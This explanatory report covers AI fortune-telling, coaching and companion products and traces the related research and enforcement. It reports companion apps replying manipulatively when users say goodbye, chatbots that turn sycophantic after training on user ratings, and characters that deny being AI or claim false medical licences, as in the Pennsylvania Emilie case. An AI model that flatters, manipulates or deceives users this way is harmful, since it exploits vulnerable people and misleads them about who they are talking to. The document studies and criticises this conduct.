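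Other experiments tested notices that contradict what follows them, as entertainment disclaimers usually do. *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings* (Clark and Lewandowsky, 2026) reports three, with 175, 275 and 223 participants. In the second, people watched an AI-altered video of a fictional official confessing to a bribe, then rated his guilt from −3 to +3. The average rating was 2.14 with no warning and 0.62 when a message had identified the video as fake. It was −0.29 among people who saw a version with the confession drowned out by noise. The warning therefore removed roughly 60% of the video's effect, and some people who believed the warning still relied on the confession. Because the characters were fictional, a few participants may have thought they were supposed to treat the video as evidence within the story. *Credibility attacks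 do not enhance the impact of deepfake warnings* reports two more experiments in which a specific warning was only partly effective.

Warnings about health advice have had a different effect. In *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (2026), people who saw notices about the risks of language models trusted them less, but were just as confident in their decisions about whether to rely on an answer. This doesn't necessarily mean the notices failed, since a person can confidently decide to ignore bad advice. But a regulator who measured only trust would overestimate their effect. In *The Transparency Trap* (2026), 378 ratings of trust in short passages of advice averaged 3.94 out of 5, and ratings were high regardless of the disclaimer.

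A warning that responds to the conversation might work better than one fixed to the screen. *Safety Nudges* (2026) describes a browser extension that flags worrying chatbot behaviour as it happens, which 45 frequent users tried for two weeks. Nearly all said it made them more aware of risks, but the changes in their trust and behaviour were mixed. The sample is small and the awareness is self-reported, so the design is promising but not yet proven.

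None of these experiments tested an entertainment disclaimer on a horoscope. A label may have changed so little because an argument about student athletes can be sound whoever wrote it. Many buyers value a reading because of its source, so a label identifying software as the author could matter more to them. But people also tend to accept vague descriptions of themselves as accurate, and a notice about authorship doesn't make the description less flattering.

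### Reminders for people who are lonely

New York and California now require some chatbots to remind users that they are not human. The public health researcher Linnea Laestadius and her colleague Celeste Campos-Castillo criticised such rules in a February 2026 opinion paper. UW-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they're talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful* summarises their argument that people who seek out a companion chatbot generally know it is not human and become attached anyway. Some confide in it because a machine will not judge or tease them, and confiding deepens attachment, so a reminder meant to weaken that attachment could strengthen it.

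They also argue that a reminder can do harm. A person who feels that only the chatbot supports them may feel lonelier when told that nobody is there. They fear that in extreme cases, a reminder that the companion is out of reach could contribute to suicidal thoughts. One user in *The Rise of AI Companions* (2025) said that when they felt low and wanted to chat, remembering that the bot was "entirely fictitious" made their loneliness worse.

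The best argument for reminders comes from the same user's account. The user's attachment had once reached a "borderline delusional level", with the characters seeming more real and sentient than intended. A reminder that most users find pointless or sad might still protect someone in that state. Supporters can also point out that the opinion paper did not test reminders, so its prediction of harm is as untested as the legislators' prediction of benefit.

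The sharpest disagreement is over when to show reminders. Tech Policy Press' earlier commentary *Why Simple Bot Transparency Won't Protect Users* suggested that lawmakers consider limiting periodic reminders to emotional or intimate conversations, where the risk of an unhealthy bond is greatest. Laestadius and Campos-Castillo think reminders could do the most damage in those conversations and may be safer when less is at stake. Companies could test both views by randomly varying the timing and measuring loneliness as well as hours of use, though they would need safeguards for users in crisis.

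A duty to answer truthfully when a user asks avoids much of this problem because it does not interrupt anyone, but it is harder to meet than it looks. *Disclosure By Design* (2026) found that chatbots were less likely to disclose that they were AI when the developer's instructions described a character at greater length, even if the instructions did not tell them to hide it. A direct instruction to disclose did not fix every system and made almost no difference to one company's voice models. Companion characters tend to have detailed backstories, so their makers have particular reason to test whether the characters disclose when asked before relying on a notice at the top of the screen.

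### When a disclaimer should count

If Lantern's founder wants to sell tarot as a game, with a disclaimer that a court should respect, the sales page has to describe a game too. "Draw three cards and see what story the software tells" is consistent with the disclaimer, but "the cards know what is coming" is not. Ofcom already holds psychic television to this standard. If the honest version sells badly, the company's customers were buying something other than a game.

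The notice also has to appear when someone is about to rely on the reading. A disclaimer in the terms of service comes months too early for a user who types "should I leave my husband?" Before drawing any cards, the app could say that it draws them at random and has no information about the marriage. People would probably learn to ignore the notice if it appeared on every screen, so the company should save it for questions on subjects such as health, money or separation. Software that can write a personal reply to such a question can usually identify it as one that needs the notice.

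Finally, the product must not contradict the notice. If a user asks whether the reading is only a game and Lantern's adviser replies that the cards have never been wrong, the company should lose the benefit of its disclaimer. The same applies if it sends a midnight alert about an urgent message from the stars. If users who take the readings seriously are more likely to renew, a company that keeps whichever version sells best may gradually select an adviser that undermines the notice, without anyone planning it. This would be visible in its conversation records.

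Lantern could also test whether its notice works by asking several hundred customers, after a reading, whether they think it predicts their future and whether they plan to act on it. The FTC accepts surveys and tests of what consumers understood as evidence of an advertisement's meaning. If a substantial share say yes, the customers have not understood the product as entertainment, regardless of what they agreed to when they signed up.

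## What AI readings, coaches and companions do to their users, 1949 to 2026

A survey like Lantern's can show whether customers take their readings seriously, but not whether the readings are accurate, because people tend to see themselves in vague descriptions. The best-known demonstration of this tendency, called the Barnum effect, used text from an astrology book.

### Why a satisfied customer proves little

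Forer's *The Fallacy of Personal Validation* (1949) describes a nightclub graphologist who defended handwriting analysis by saying that clients confirmed the results. Forer, a clinical psychologist, replied that a psychologist could get the same confirmation blindfolded.

An experiment on Forer's own introductory class supported this. The 39 students filled in a questionnaire about hobbies, reading and ambitions, and a week later each received a typed personality sketch with their name on it. Every sketch contained the same 13 statements, most of them from a newsstand astrology book. Nobody noticed, because a quiz that day had given Forer a reason to seat the students apart.

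The students rated how well the sketch revealed their basic characteristics, from 0 to 5. The average rating was 4.26, and only five students gave the sketch less than 4. On average they marked 10.2 of the 13 statements as true, though they marked some statements true much more often than others.

| Statement | True | False | Could not tell |
|---|---|---|---|
| "You have a tendency to be critical of yourself." | 38 | 0 | 1 |
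| "You have a great deal of unused capacity" | 23 | 1 | 15 |
| "Your sexual adjustment has presented problems for you." | 18 | 9 | 12 |
| "Some of your aspirations tend to be pretty unrealistic." | 12 | 9 | 18 |

Lantern's "You have strength you have never used" is almost the same as the statement about unused capacity. Only one student rejected that statement, while 15 said they could not tell, which is probably the right answer to a claim that can't be checked.

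Students' ratings of the questionnaire were not significantly related to how many of the sketch's statements they accepted. The harshest critic accepted five statements and rated the sketch 2, but gave the questionnaire a 4. Evidently, a customer can notice that much of a reading is wrong and still trust the method behind it. Forer called a client's agreement with a description "personal validation" and argued that it is useless as evidence when the description would fit almost anyone.

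The result came from one class with a trusted teacher, which is a narrow test, but it has held up. *The Barnum Effect*, a set of lecture slides from the University of Western Ontario, gives an average of 4.2 for replications in the 1970s and 1980s. According to a teaching page from the University of Nantes, the effect is stronger when the description is mostly flattering, when people think it is unique to them, and when they trust its source. An app that greets users by name and credits an advanced AI can easily meet all three conditions.

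In *Super-intelligence or Superstition?* (2024), Lee, Amores and colleagues had 238 people complete sham astrology and personality assessments and play an investment game, then showed them invented predictions about their future investing. The predictions supposedly came from AI, astrology or personality psychology. On a seven-point scale, people rated the AI predictions 0.66 points more valid than the astrological ones and about as valid as the psychological ones. They rated unfavourable predictions 1.19 points less valid than favourable ones, whatever the source. People who believed the astrology also tended to believe the AI, so Lantern might attract many of the same customers whether it credited astrology or AI.

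Success stories shared online also mislead new users into expecting accurate readings. *Divination by Prompt* (2026) examines Chinese social media posts about fortune-telling with DeepSeek, a Chinese language model. Many users who took a position called its readings highly accurate, sometimes "scarily" so. The study attributes this partly to selective memory, since users may remember a correct guess, such as a childhood change of school, and forget the wrong ones.

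### What a model can infer from what people write

Language models can also produce descriptions of people that researchers can test. Most studies use the Big Five personality traits (openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism). A model scores each trait from what someone has written or said, and researchers compare those scores with the person's scores on a standard questionnaire. A correlation of 1 would mean that the two sets of scores rise and fall together perfectly, and 0 that they have no linear relationship.

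In *Can LLMs Assess Personality?*, Matšenas, Lello and colleagues (2026) had 33 people each hold 20 short conversations with a chatbot, on subjects such as a recent mistake or where they would like to travel. Correlations between the chatbot's personality scores and those from a questionnaire ranged from 0.38 for agreeableness to 0.58 for extraversion. If scores follow a bell curve, a correlation of 0.58 means the chatbot and the questionnaire would put a person in the same half of the population for extraversion about 70% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

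Results from ordinary interviews were much weaker. Zhu, Jin and Coifman (2025), in *Can LLMs Infer Personality from Real-World Conversations?*, gave three models transcripts of American adults talking about recent emotional and social experiences. No correlation exceeded 0.27, which would place people on the correct side of the median about 59% of the time. *Mind Reading or Misreading?* (2025) describes an earlier experiment in which correlations averaged about 0.44 when the chatbot's task was to assess personality and were lowest when it acted as an ordinary assistant. These findings matter for coaching apps that claim to learn who their users are from everyday chat.

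The most favourable evidence comes from *Assessing personality using zero-shot generative AI scoring of brief open-ended text* (2026), in which commercial models scored people's spontaneous thoughts and video diaries. The scores agreed with people's self-ratings at least as well as ratings by other people usually do. But the University of Michigan's *Say what's on your mind, and AI can tell* notes that the study did not compare the models' ratings with those of friends or family. Models have also improved quickly, so the weak results from 2025 may understate what current ones can do.

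A customer could easily misjudge such a product. Participants in the study by Matšenas and colleagues rated both the chatbot's and the questionnaire's results at about 4 out of 5 for accuracy, even for the two traits on which the results differed significantly. When Zhu and colleagues ran one model three times on the same interviews, its scores for conscientiousness were almost identical each time, but no model's scores for that trait had a correlation above 0.25 with the questionnaire scores. A user who repeats an app's test and gets the same answer has therefore learned little about whether it is right.

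The questionnaire is also an imperfect standard, because it relies on what people report about themselves. An app that reproduced the answers perfectly would tell users only what they were already willing to report, so its accuracy would be weak support for advertising that promises hidden insight.

A regulator could instead show each of 100 Lantern users five readings, with any user-supplied facts removed, and ask them to pick their own. If about 20 users picked correctly, they would have done no better than chance. Forer similarly recommended that a method should make varied predictions that distinguish one client from another. "You are more outgoing than most people" could pass such a test, but "You have strength you have never used" could not because it would appear to fit everyone.

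### How a company tunes a product for engagement

A company that wants to increase engagement needs a number to maximise, such as session length (how long a conversation lasts), return rate (the share of users who come back within a day or week) or renewal rate (the share who pay again). *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) examined six companion apps and found that three carried advertising and five sold paid extras, so longer use could bring in money in more than one way. Claypool cites average daily use of up to 93 minutes for Character.AI, a popular companion app, 18 minutes more than for TikTok.

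The company then tests changes. Suppose Lantern gives 10,000 users its current adviser and another 10,000 an adviser that ends every reply with a question. If 42% of the first group and 45% of the second return the next day, Lantern keeps the questions. Nobody has to read the conversations or know why the change worked.

The adviser's standing instructions, or system prompt, are the easiest to change, since one sentence can make the adviser warmer or more inquisitive. Memory lets it ask how the user's interview went yesterday. Notifications let it start a conversation the user had not planned.

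Training on users' reactions changes the model itself. The company collects ratings, such as a thumbs-up, or records whether people kept talking. It trains a second model to predict which replies will score well, then adjusts the chatbot to produce more of them. Suppose a user admits to reading a partner's private messages. The chatbot could reply that anyone would have been worried, or that this was a breach of trust. If most users prefer the first reply, the chatbot will learn to reassure people in similar situations, which is sycophancy even if nobody at the company intended it.

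In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o that had made the model noticeably more flattering. It later said that a new training signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had probably contributed to the change.

It is much harder to establish which tests a particular companion company has run. Claypool argues that companies have a strong incentive to maximise how many users they have, how much time those users spend on their products and how much sensitive information users disclose. A company's experiment records would show whether it acted on that incentive.

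### What flattery does to advice

*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) measured how readily 11 models took the user's side. The material included 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. Forum users had judged the poster to be at fault in every case, but on average the models told the poster they were not at fault in 51% of them. In the version published in *Science* in 2026, models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did.

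In one of the experiments, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot. One version agreed with them about as readily as commercial models do, and the other agreed less readily. People who got the more agreeable version rated themselves about a point more in the right on a seven-point scale, and about half a point less willing to apologise or repair the relationship. They also rated its answers 9% higher and were more willing to use it again. The experiment measured intentions straight after the chat, so it doesn't show whether people went on to apologise less. But it shows why training on user ratings is dangerous, since the ratings would have favoured the version that made people less willing to repair the relationship.

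*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) followed 1,364 Americans for three weeks. The researchers assigned people to an agreeable, neutral or challenging chatbot, all built on the same model, or to no chatbot. Those with a chatbot had 12 conversations on topics such as neglecting sleep or ending a friendship, chosen because uncritical support could do harm.

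After three weeks, people with the agreeable chatbot were nearly as inclined to seek personal advice from it as from friends and family. Their satisfaction with their social lives averaged 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 for people with the neutral chatbot. This difference is small, and the study was too short to show whether it would grow or fade. But people with the agreeable chatbot spent no less time with others, and their emotional well-being was no worse. The effects were not concentrated among people with weaker social ties.

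In a separate experiment, 500 people tried all three chatbots without labels and chose one to continue with. Of these, 54.6% chose the agreeable one. They tended to say it understood them best, but were no more likely than others to say it gave the most useful advice. Letting users choose in a settings menu would therefore help the large minority who want something else, but most would still choose a chatbot that flatters them.

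Whether an AI's agreeableness harms users depends partly on what they are buying. An agreeable companion may give someone the sympathetic company they want at the end of a bad day. But a coach's customers are paying for judgment, and agreeableness makes that judgment worse while making it seem better to them.

### What companion apps reply to "goodbye"

De Freitas and colleagues also studied how companions respond when a user tries to leave. They had GPT-4o play a user who exchanged four messages with a companion and then said goodbye. They did this 200 times on each of six apps, and two coders judged whether the companion's reply to the goodbye was manipulative.

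The rates of manipulative replies were 59% for PolyBuzz, 57% for Talkie, 31% for Replika, 26.5% for Character.ai and 13.5% for Chai. The average across the five apps was 37.4%. The sixth, Flourish, a wellness app run as a public benefit corporation, produced none.

The researchers then tested such replies in an experiment with 1,161 adults. Each participant chatted with a companion for 15 minutes, sent a goodbye and received one of six replies. They could then leave or stay for up to ten more minutes. Another 1,137 people only read a goodbye and a reply, then rated from 0 to 100 how likely they would be to stop using the app.

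| Reply to the goodbye | Extra seconds | Further messages | Intention to stop using the app |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral farewell | 16 | 0.2 | 46 |
| Hints at something left to say | 98 | 3.6 | 43 |
| Grabs the user's arm (in words) | 63 | 1.6 | 74 |
| Demands an answer | 55 | 1.5 | 60 |
| "You're leaving already?" | 43 | 1.0 | 48 |
| "I exist solely for you" | 42 | 0.9 | 70 |

The teasing reply kept people longest and put them off no more than a neutral farewell did, so a company that watched only for angry customers would keep it and drop the needy and coercive ones. Complaints are therefore a poor guide to which designs best keep people from leaving.

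De Freitas and colleagues found that curiosity explained much of the effect of the teasing reply, and that anger led people to send more messages after all the manipulative replies. Enjoyment did not explain why people stayed. In a sample of 250 people who wrote back, 75% repeated that they wanted to leave. Many were polite. One, whose AI companion had just described grabbing their arm, suggested talking again "after 8:00 pm EST".

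In the experiment, the tactic added at most about 80 seconds to a single session, which had a prominent button for ending the conversation. So little unwanted chat is hardly the substantial injury that an unfairness case requires. People kept writing while trying to leave, which would help a regulator argue that the tactic is hard to avoid, but not that it does harm.

The audit also does not establish why the apps reply this way. The researchers see the replies as a product of design, and Flourish, which produced none, shows that a companion app can work without them. But language models learn from fiction that includes many clingy lovers, and on several of these apps the researchers talked to popular characters, many of which users create. A model could therefore produce pleading replies without anyone having tuned it to do so. Chai also carried advertising, but its rate of such replies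 was less than a quarter of PolyBuzz's, so the business model alone does not explain the differences between apps.

Users said goodbye in only 11% to 23% of conversations in three collections, although the share passed half in very long conversations on some of the services. The tactic therefore mainly reaches the most engaged users.

### Loneliness, dependence and coaching

Critics of AI companions most often cite a trial by OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025) reports on 981 people who exchanged more than 300,000 messages with a chatbot over four weeks. Participants who used the chatbot for longer each day were lonelier, spent less time socialising, and showed more emotional dependence on the chatbot and more problematic use.

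Claypool takes this to suggest that reliance on companions can worsen loneliness. The trial gives that conclusion only limited support, because the researchers assigned the kind of conversation but let people decide how long to talk, and lonely people may have chosen to talk more. The trial also used ChatGPT, which is not primarily a companion app.

There is better evidence of a short-term benefit. In the Harvard research, 15-minute conversations with companions over a week eased loneliness about as much as human contact and, Claypool notes, more than watching YouTube videos. Claypool also describes a survey of 1,000 students who used Replika, in which 3%, or about 30 people, credited it with stopping suicidal thoughts. Nobody can confirm their accounts without a comparison group, but a regulator weighing restrictions on companions should not ignore them.

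Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026), in *Tailored to you*, had 992 people talk to a chatbot about their relationships on five consecutive days. One group's chatbot had access to earlier conversations, another's had a profile of the user from a long survey, and the third's had no information about the user. People felt closer to the chatbot with each session, whichever version they had. By the end they were more comfortable asking a chatbot for advice than asking a friend or an expert.

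Participants in the memory group and the group without personal information became less comfortable asking other people, but those in the group with survey profiles did not. The researchers guess that a chatbot working from a survey seems more obviously a machine, so people are less likely to treat it as a substitute for a friend. Everyone in the trial used a chatbot, so the trial cannot show how attitudes would have changed without one.

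There is little evidence that AI coaching improves people's lives. In a 2025 trial by Luettgau and colleagues, people talked to an AI for 20 minutes about subjects such as health, careers and relationships. Akbulut and colleagues report that participants said they followed the AI's advice, but the title of the trial's paper says it "does not improve their well-being". Ibrahim and colleagues found no clear effect on emotional well-being in their own trial, and they cite the Luettgau trial along with two others that also found none.

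These were short tests of general-purpose models. A structured programme with a measurable goal, such as saving money or training for a race, might do better. Purpose's survey of how many users found its app "life-changing" cannot show whether one does, because it is close to what Forer called personal validation.

Average effects this small would make it hard to prove substantial injury to the typical user. They are much weaker evidence about rare, severe harm, such as the suicides at issue in some lawsuits, because a trial with 1,000 people may include nobody in that kind of crisis.

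### A human psychic and an AI product compared

Hourly price is the easiest difference to establish. The Skeptic puts Astrotalk's lowest prices at 50 cents a minute for a phone call with an astrologer and a dollar for ten minutes of text.

| Service | Price | Cost of an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Miss Cleo's hotline, after the free minutes | $4.99 a minute | $299.40 |
| Astrotalk by phone | $0.50 a minute | $30.00 |
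| Astrotalk by text | $1 for ten minutes | $6.00 |
| Purpose, used an hour a day | $19.99 a month | about $0.67 |
| Replika, used an hour a day | $79.99 a year | about $0.22 |
| Replika, used an hour a month | $79.99 a year | about $6.67 |

The app figures assume that the plan does not limit use. Replika costs less per hour only with heavy use. Someone who opens it for an hour a month pays slightly more per hour than someone who texts an Indian astrologer.

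An app can also remember more than a psychic, because it can keep every message for years. A psychic may know a few regular clients well, but hotline callers often reached a stranger. It is less certain that memory makes people more attached. Akbulut and colleagues found that memory did not increase closeness over five days, although people whose chatbot had memory began to disclose personal details at a faster rate. They also describe an earlier trial by Kirk and colleagues, in which memory made people more likely to see the AI as a friend than as a tool but did not make it more appealing. Neither trial included anyone who had confided in the same chatbot for a year.

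Tailoring had similarly limited effects. *Annie, Are You Okay?* (2026) found that when an AI adapted its advice to the user's situation, people's ratings of how much it had influenced their decision rose from 4.46 to 5.20, but detected no change in seven other ratings, including the quality of the advice, trust and the wish to return. In the trial by Akbulut and colleagues, people recognised that the two personalised chatbots knew more about them, but were at first less willing to follow the chatbots' advice. The claim that an app can read and hook a customer better than a skilled psychic is conjecture, because none of these experiments included a psychic, who can also watch the client's face or listen to their voice.

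AI companions differ more clearly from human advisers in scale. Astrotalk claims to connect customers with 50,000 astrologers, and it would have to persuade each of them to change how they speak, whereas a companion company can change a character's goodbye for every user in an afternoon. If the teasing reply worked as well outside the laboratory, a million goodbyes would produce nearly 23,000 additional hours of chat. Ibrahim and colleagues argue that even small effects on each person could matter across hundreds of millions of users. That is plausible, but nobody has measured such an effect in a whole population.

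In principle, an AI product is also easier to investigate than a psychic. An investigator who suspects a psychic of frightening clients usually has to rely on the clients' memories or send someone undercover. De Freitas and colleagues collected 1,200 replies by having a model chat with six apps, and a regulator could repeat such a test after every update. The regulator could also use the company's logs to check exactly what the product told a particular customer, which version of the prompt it used and which experiment the customer was in.

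Outside tests miss some of an app's most important behavior. De Freitas and colleagues used new accounts or fresh conversations each time, so they could not see how an app treats someone who has confided in it for months. Only the company's records would show that, if it has kept them. A regulator that demands those records will also be reading things that people told a chatbot because they thought nobody else would see them.

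## Enforcement against AI companions, coaches and advisers, 2023 to 2026

Regulators have rarely read users' chats. In the cases they have finished, they relied on evidence much easier to get, such as a sign-up page with no age check or an advertising claim that the company had never tested. Legal claims about how a companion's design affects users have produced an early ruling and a settlement.

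### Replika in Italy and Washington

Italy's data protection authority acted first, ordering Luka in February 2023 to block Replika in Italy after press reports and its own preliminary checks. On 10 April 2025 it fined the company €5 million under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, which requires companies to have a recognised ground, such as consent or a contract, before using personal data.

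*AI*, a case summary from the European Data Protection Board, sets out the findings. Until 2 February 2023 Luka had not identified its legal ground for processing users' data, and its privacy policy was inadequate in several respects. Luka had said that minors could not use Replika, but it had no way to check users' ages, either at registration or later. The authority also found the age check Luka has since added deficient, so Luka had to change its practices as well as pay a fine.

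The authority could establish most of this from Luka's documents and screens. It described Replika as a possible confidant, therapist, romantic partner or mentor, which helps explain its concern, but a weather app with the same failings would have broken many of the same rules. If Luka adopted a proper privacy policy and a working age check, Replika could go on treating adults exactly as before. The authority also reserved the right to examine separately whether Luka has a legal ground for using data at every stage of its AI system's life. That examination would presumably cover training, so it could affect the product more than the fine did.

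The American complaint against Replika was broader, but it came from private groups. In January 2025, three of them asked the FTC to investigate Luka for deceptive marketing and product design, according to the Tech Justice Law Project's *TJLP, Young People’s Alliance, and Encode File FTC Complaint* (2025). Adam Billen of Encode, one of the three, said that Replika promised a "professional girlfriend and therapist" that would cure loneliness and treat mental illness, but provided "a manipulative platform engineered to exploit users".

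The FTC could test the promise of a cure by asking Luka for its evidence. Manipulation is harder to prove, because the agency would have to show that it meets the legal definition of deception or unfairness. Luka says it designed Replika to complement human relationships, which does not answer the charge about its advertising. A petition like this one does not oblige the FTC to act, and the agency usually keeps its investigations confidential.

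On 11 September 2025 the FTC ordered seven companies to answer questions about companion chatbots. They included Character Technologies, Meta and OpenAI, but not Luka. *FTC Launches Inquiry Into AI Chatbots Acting as Companions*, a summary by the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit, says the FTC asked how the companies make money from users' interactions and how they process what users type. The FTC issued the orders under section 6(b) of the FTC Act, which lets it demand information for a study without accusing anyone of breaking the law. It cannot impose a penalty through the inquiry, but it may use what it learns to open a case.

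The FTC had been more accusatory in January 2025, when it announced it had referred a complaint about Snap's My AI chatbot to the Justice Department. *Federal Trade Commission Refers Complaint to the Justice Department* (2025), by the privacy group EPIC, reports that the FTC cited a risk of harm to children and had "reason to believe" that Snap was breaking the law or about to. The FTC gave no details of its investigation, so outsiders could not tell whether the problem lay in the chatbot's replies, its design or Snap's promises about it.

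### The robot lawyer

The FTC finished a case against DoNotPay, which sold subscriptions to a chatbot it called "the world's first robot lawyer". In a complaint announced in September 2024, the FTC alleged that DoNotPay had never tested whether the chatbot worked as well as a human lawyer, and had not hired or retained lawyers to check its legal features. Under US advertising law, a company deceives its customers if it makes an objective claim without adequate evidence, so the FTC did not have to prove that the chatbot gave bad advice.

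In letters to people who had commented on the settlement, the FTC (2025) described two further DoNotPay claims as false or misleading. The company had said that it could find legal violations on a small business's website using only the customer's email address, and that a general subscription included features that subscribers did not get.

DoNotPay settled without admitting or denying the allegations, according to the ABA Journal's *'Robot lawyer' website DoNotPay settles FTC claims it couldn't deliver on promises*. The final order of January 2025 required it to pay $193,000 and notify people who had subscribed between 2021 and 2023. The company may also no longer claim, without adequate proof, that the chatbot can do the work of a human lawyer. The restriction covers claims about "any professional service", so it would also apply if the company claimed that its chatbot performs like a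 therapist.

The DoNotPay order is probably the most useful precedent for AI coaching. Like DoNotPay, Purpose compares its software with a professional, claiming that its app gets to know users faster than a therapist does. The order binds only DoNotPay, but the FTC could reasonably ask Purpose what testing supports its claim.

Some commenters wanted the FTC's order against DoNotPay to go further. EPIC asked for disclaimers about errors, an explanation of how the AI works and limits on data collection. The Center for AI and Digital Policy asked for audits before release and throughout the product's life. The FTC declined, mainly because it thought a broad ban on misleading claims would stop the conduct it had challenged. DoNotPay can therefore keep selling an untested adviser, provided it stops making claims it cannot support. This helps buyers choosing between the chatbot and a lawyer, but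 not users who never saw the advertising and follow bad advice.

### Garcia v. Character Technologies

Character.AI lets people create characters and talk to them. Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, began using the app in April 2023 and, according to his mother, became addicted to it. He believed he had fallen in love with a character based on Daenerys Targaryen from *Game of Thrones*. He died by suicide in February 2024, shortly after his last exchange with the character. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued Character Technologies, its two founders and Google, where the founders had worked on an earlier chatbot.

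In *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc.* (2025), Judge Anne Conway of the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida let most of the case proceed. At that stage, a judge assumes that the plaintiff's factual allegations are true and asks whether they would support a legal claim, so Conway did not decide what caused Sewell's death.

The defendants argued mainly that the First Amendment protects the chatbot's output as speech that users have a right to receive, and they compared its characters with those in video games. Conway agreed that the company could assert its users' rights, much as a beer seller had once challenged a law on behalf of customers it could not serve. But she wrote that the defendants had failed to explain "why words strung together by an LLM [large language model] are speech", and she was not prepared to hold "at this stage" that they are. She drew on a 2024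 opinion in which Justice Amy Coney Barrett asked whether any human has made an expressive choice when a company leaves a decision to a language model.

Goldman, in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, calls this clearly wrong, because speech is stringing words together. He thinks a court could more sensibly ask who the speaker was. *Chiles* has since strengthened his criticism, but a human counsellor chose the words in that case, so it does not settle Barrett's question.

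Conway also had to decide whether an app is a product. Makers can be liable for harm caused by their defective products even if they were not careless, but courts generally refuse to treat words and ideas as products. She allowed Garcia's product claims where they concerned defects in the app rather than the ideas expressed in it. Garcia had complained that the app did not confirm users' ages, did not let them report problems or exclude indecent content, and gave its characters human mannerisms such as "Uhm".

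An age check is fairly easy to separate from a conversation. (Goldman argued that the First Amendment forbids the government to require age checks online, but in June 2025 the Supreme Court upheld such a requirement for pornography sites.) A companion's mannerisms are harder to separate, and Goldman thinks the distinction between design and speech fails entirely because nobody can discuss an app's defects without discussing what it does. The replies to "goodbye" that De Freitas and colleagues collected illustrate his point. A company that tunes its companion to ask "You're leaving already?" is making a design choice about what the companion says.

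Garcia's claim under Florida's deceptive practices law also survived. She alleged that the company promoted characters that insisted they were real people and characters labelled "Psychologist" or "Therapist". Conway found both allegations specific enough to describe deception. But Garcia did not specifically allege that Sewell believed the therapist characters held licences, and Conway based the finding that he was harmed on the characters' human-like design.

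Goldman sees none of this as marketing. He considers a character's claim to be real part of the app's editorial content, and thinks the professional labels sound more like gameplay. *Argello* similarly distinguished an offer to tell a fortune from the fortune itself. On Character.AI, a label helps users decide which character to open, so it works much like a fortune-teller's sign. The claim "I am a real person" appears within the product itself, where it could be fiction, though that reading is less convincing if the user has stepped out of the story to ask.

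Character.AI's chats carried a notice that everything the characters said was made up. Conway's order does not mention it, so *Garcia* is no authority on whether such a disclaimer protects a company. The notice could have mattered at trial, because under Florida law a claim for failure to warn generally fails if the person did not read the warning or already knew the risk. Garcia could have answered with the complaint's allegations that a boy of Sewell's age could not understand that the character was not real, and that many characters denied being chatbots when users asked.

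After the ruling, a company spokesperson told Courthouse News that the court "was not ready to rule on all of Character.AI's arguments". The court never ruled on all of them, and in January 2026 Garcia and families in several other states agreed to settle with Character Technologies and Google on terms they did not publish.

### Chatbots that claim to hold a licence

It is much easier to prove that a chatbot falsely claimed to hold a licence than that its design is harmful. In the Consumer Federation of America's *In re Unlicensed Practice of Medicine and Mental Health Provider Impersonation* (June 2025), 22 organisations asked for an investigation of AI character platforms. Two months later, Texas attorney general Ken Paxton began investigating whether Character Technologies and Meta had deceptively marketed chatbots as mental health tools. Character Technologies replied that its user-created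 characters are fictional and meant for entertainment, and that its notices make this clear. Texas had already opened an investigation into the company's treatment of children in December 2024.

Pennsylvania's State Board of Medicine, part of the Department of State, filed a case on behalf of the Commonwealth on 1 May 2026. Governor Josh Shapiro announced it. The Pennsylvania Department of State's *Petition for Review in the Nature of a Complaint in Equity* (2026) describes how an investigator opened a free account, searched for "psychiatry" and chose a character called Emilie, described as "Doctor of psychiatry. You are her patient." Users had interacted with the character about 45,500 times by mid-April.

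The investigator wrote that he felt sad, empty and tired. The chatbot mentioned depression and asked whether he wanted to book an assessment. He asked whether it could assess him for medication, and it answered that this was "within my remit as a Doctor". It claimed a degree from Imperial College London, seven years in practice and registration in Britain. When he asked about Pennsylvania, it said it was licensed there too and gave an invalid licence number.

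The board sued under the Medical Practice Act, which makes it unlawful to practise medicine, or offer to, without a licence. A court can stop the practice without proof that it injured anyone, or that the company advertised deceptively or charged for the chat. In the Commonwealth of Pennsylvania's *Shapiro Administration Sues Character.AI*, the state says it wants a preliminary injunction, which would stop the conduct while the case continues. The request was apparently undecided in December 2026.

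Character Technologies could argue that the Emilie chat was role-play, since "You are her patient" sounds like the start of a scene, and that users create most characters. But Garcia alleged that even custom characters depend mainly on the company's programming and training data, and no user typed the false licence number. The board's case would be weaker if it asked the court to ban every conversation about depression, because *Chiles* protects a counsellor's words as speech. A false licence number, by contrast, is a factual claim that the state can check in its own register.

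The lawsuit did not quickly change the industry. White (2026), in *As Pennsylvania cracks down on AI*, tested characters on Talkie, Janitor, Kindroid, Replika and Nomi.AI a month later, and each gave a false Pennsylvania medical licence number when prompted. On some sites the reporter had to create the doctor by writing a description, so the test shows how the software responds when someone sets up the role, but not how often ordinary users meet a fake doctor by accident.

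Private plaintiffs are trying a similar theory against general chatbots. CBS News' *ChatGPT gave a man unlicensed medical advice, leading to mental health crisis* reports a claim that OpenAI broke California law when ChatGPT advised a man on treatment for his mental health. According to Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice*, a Florida pastor alleges that ChatGPT gave him dangerous health advice "often couched with spiritual guidance", and that he delayed care until he had a massive pulmonary embolism. *Ballard* would protect any religious doctrine in those messages, but doctors can testify about the medical advice.

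Kentucky's January 2026 lawsuit against Character Technologies focuses more on children than on credentials, accusing the company of endangering minors and misleading the public about the risk. In a later filing quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026), a coalition of states including Kentucky says the company marketed the app as harmless entertainment "despite knowing that its chatbots posed serious safety risks". If that is right, the company's own safety reports could prove the deception.

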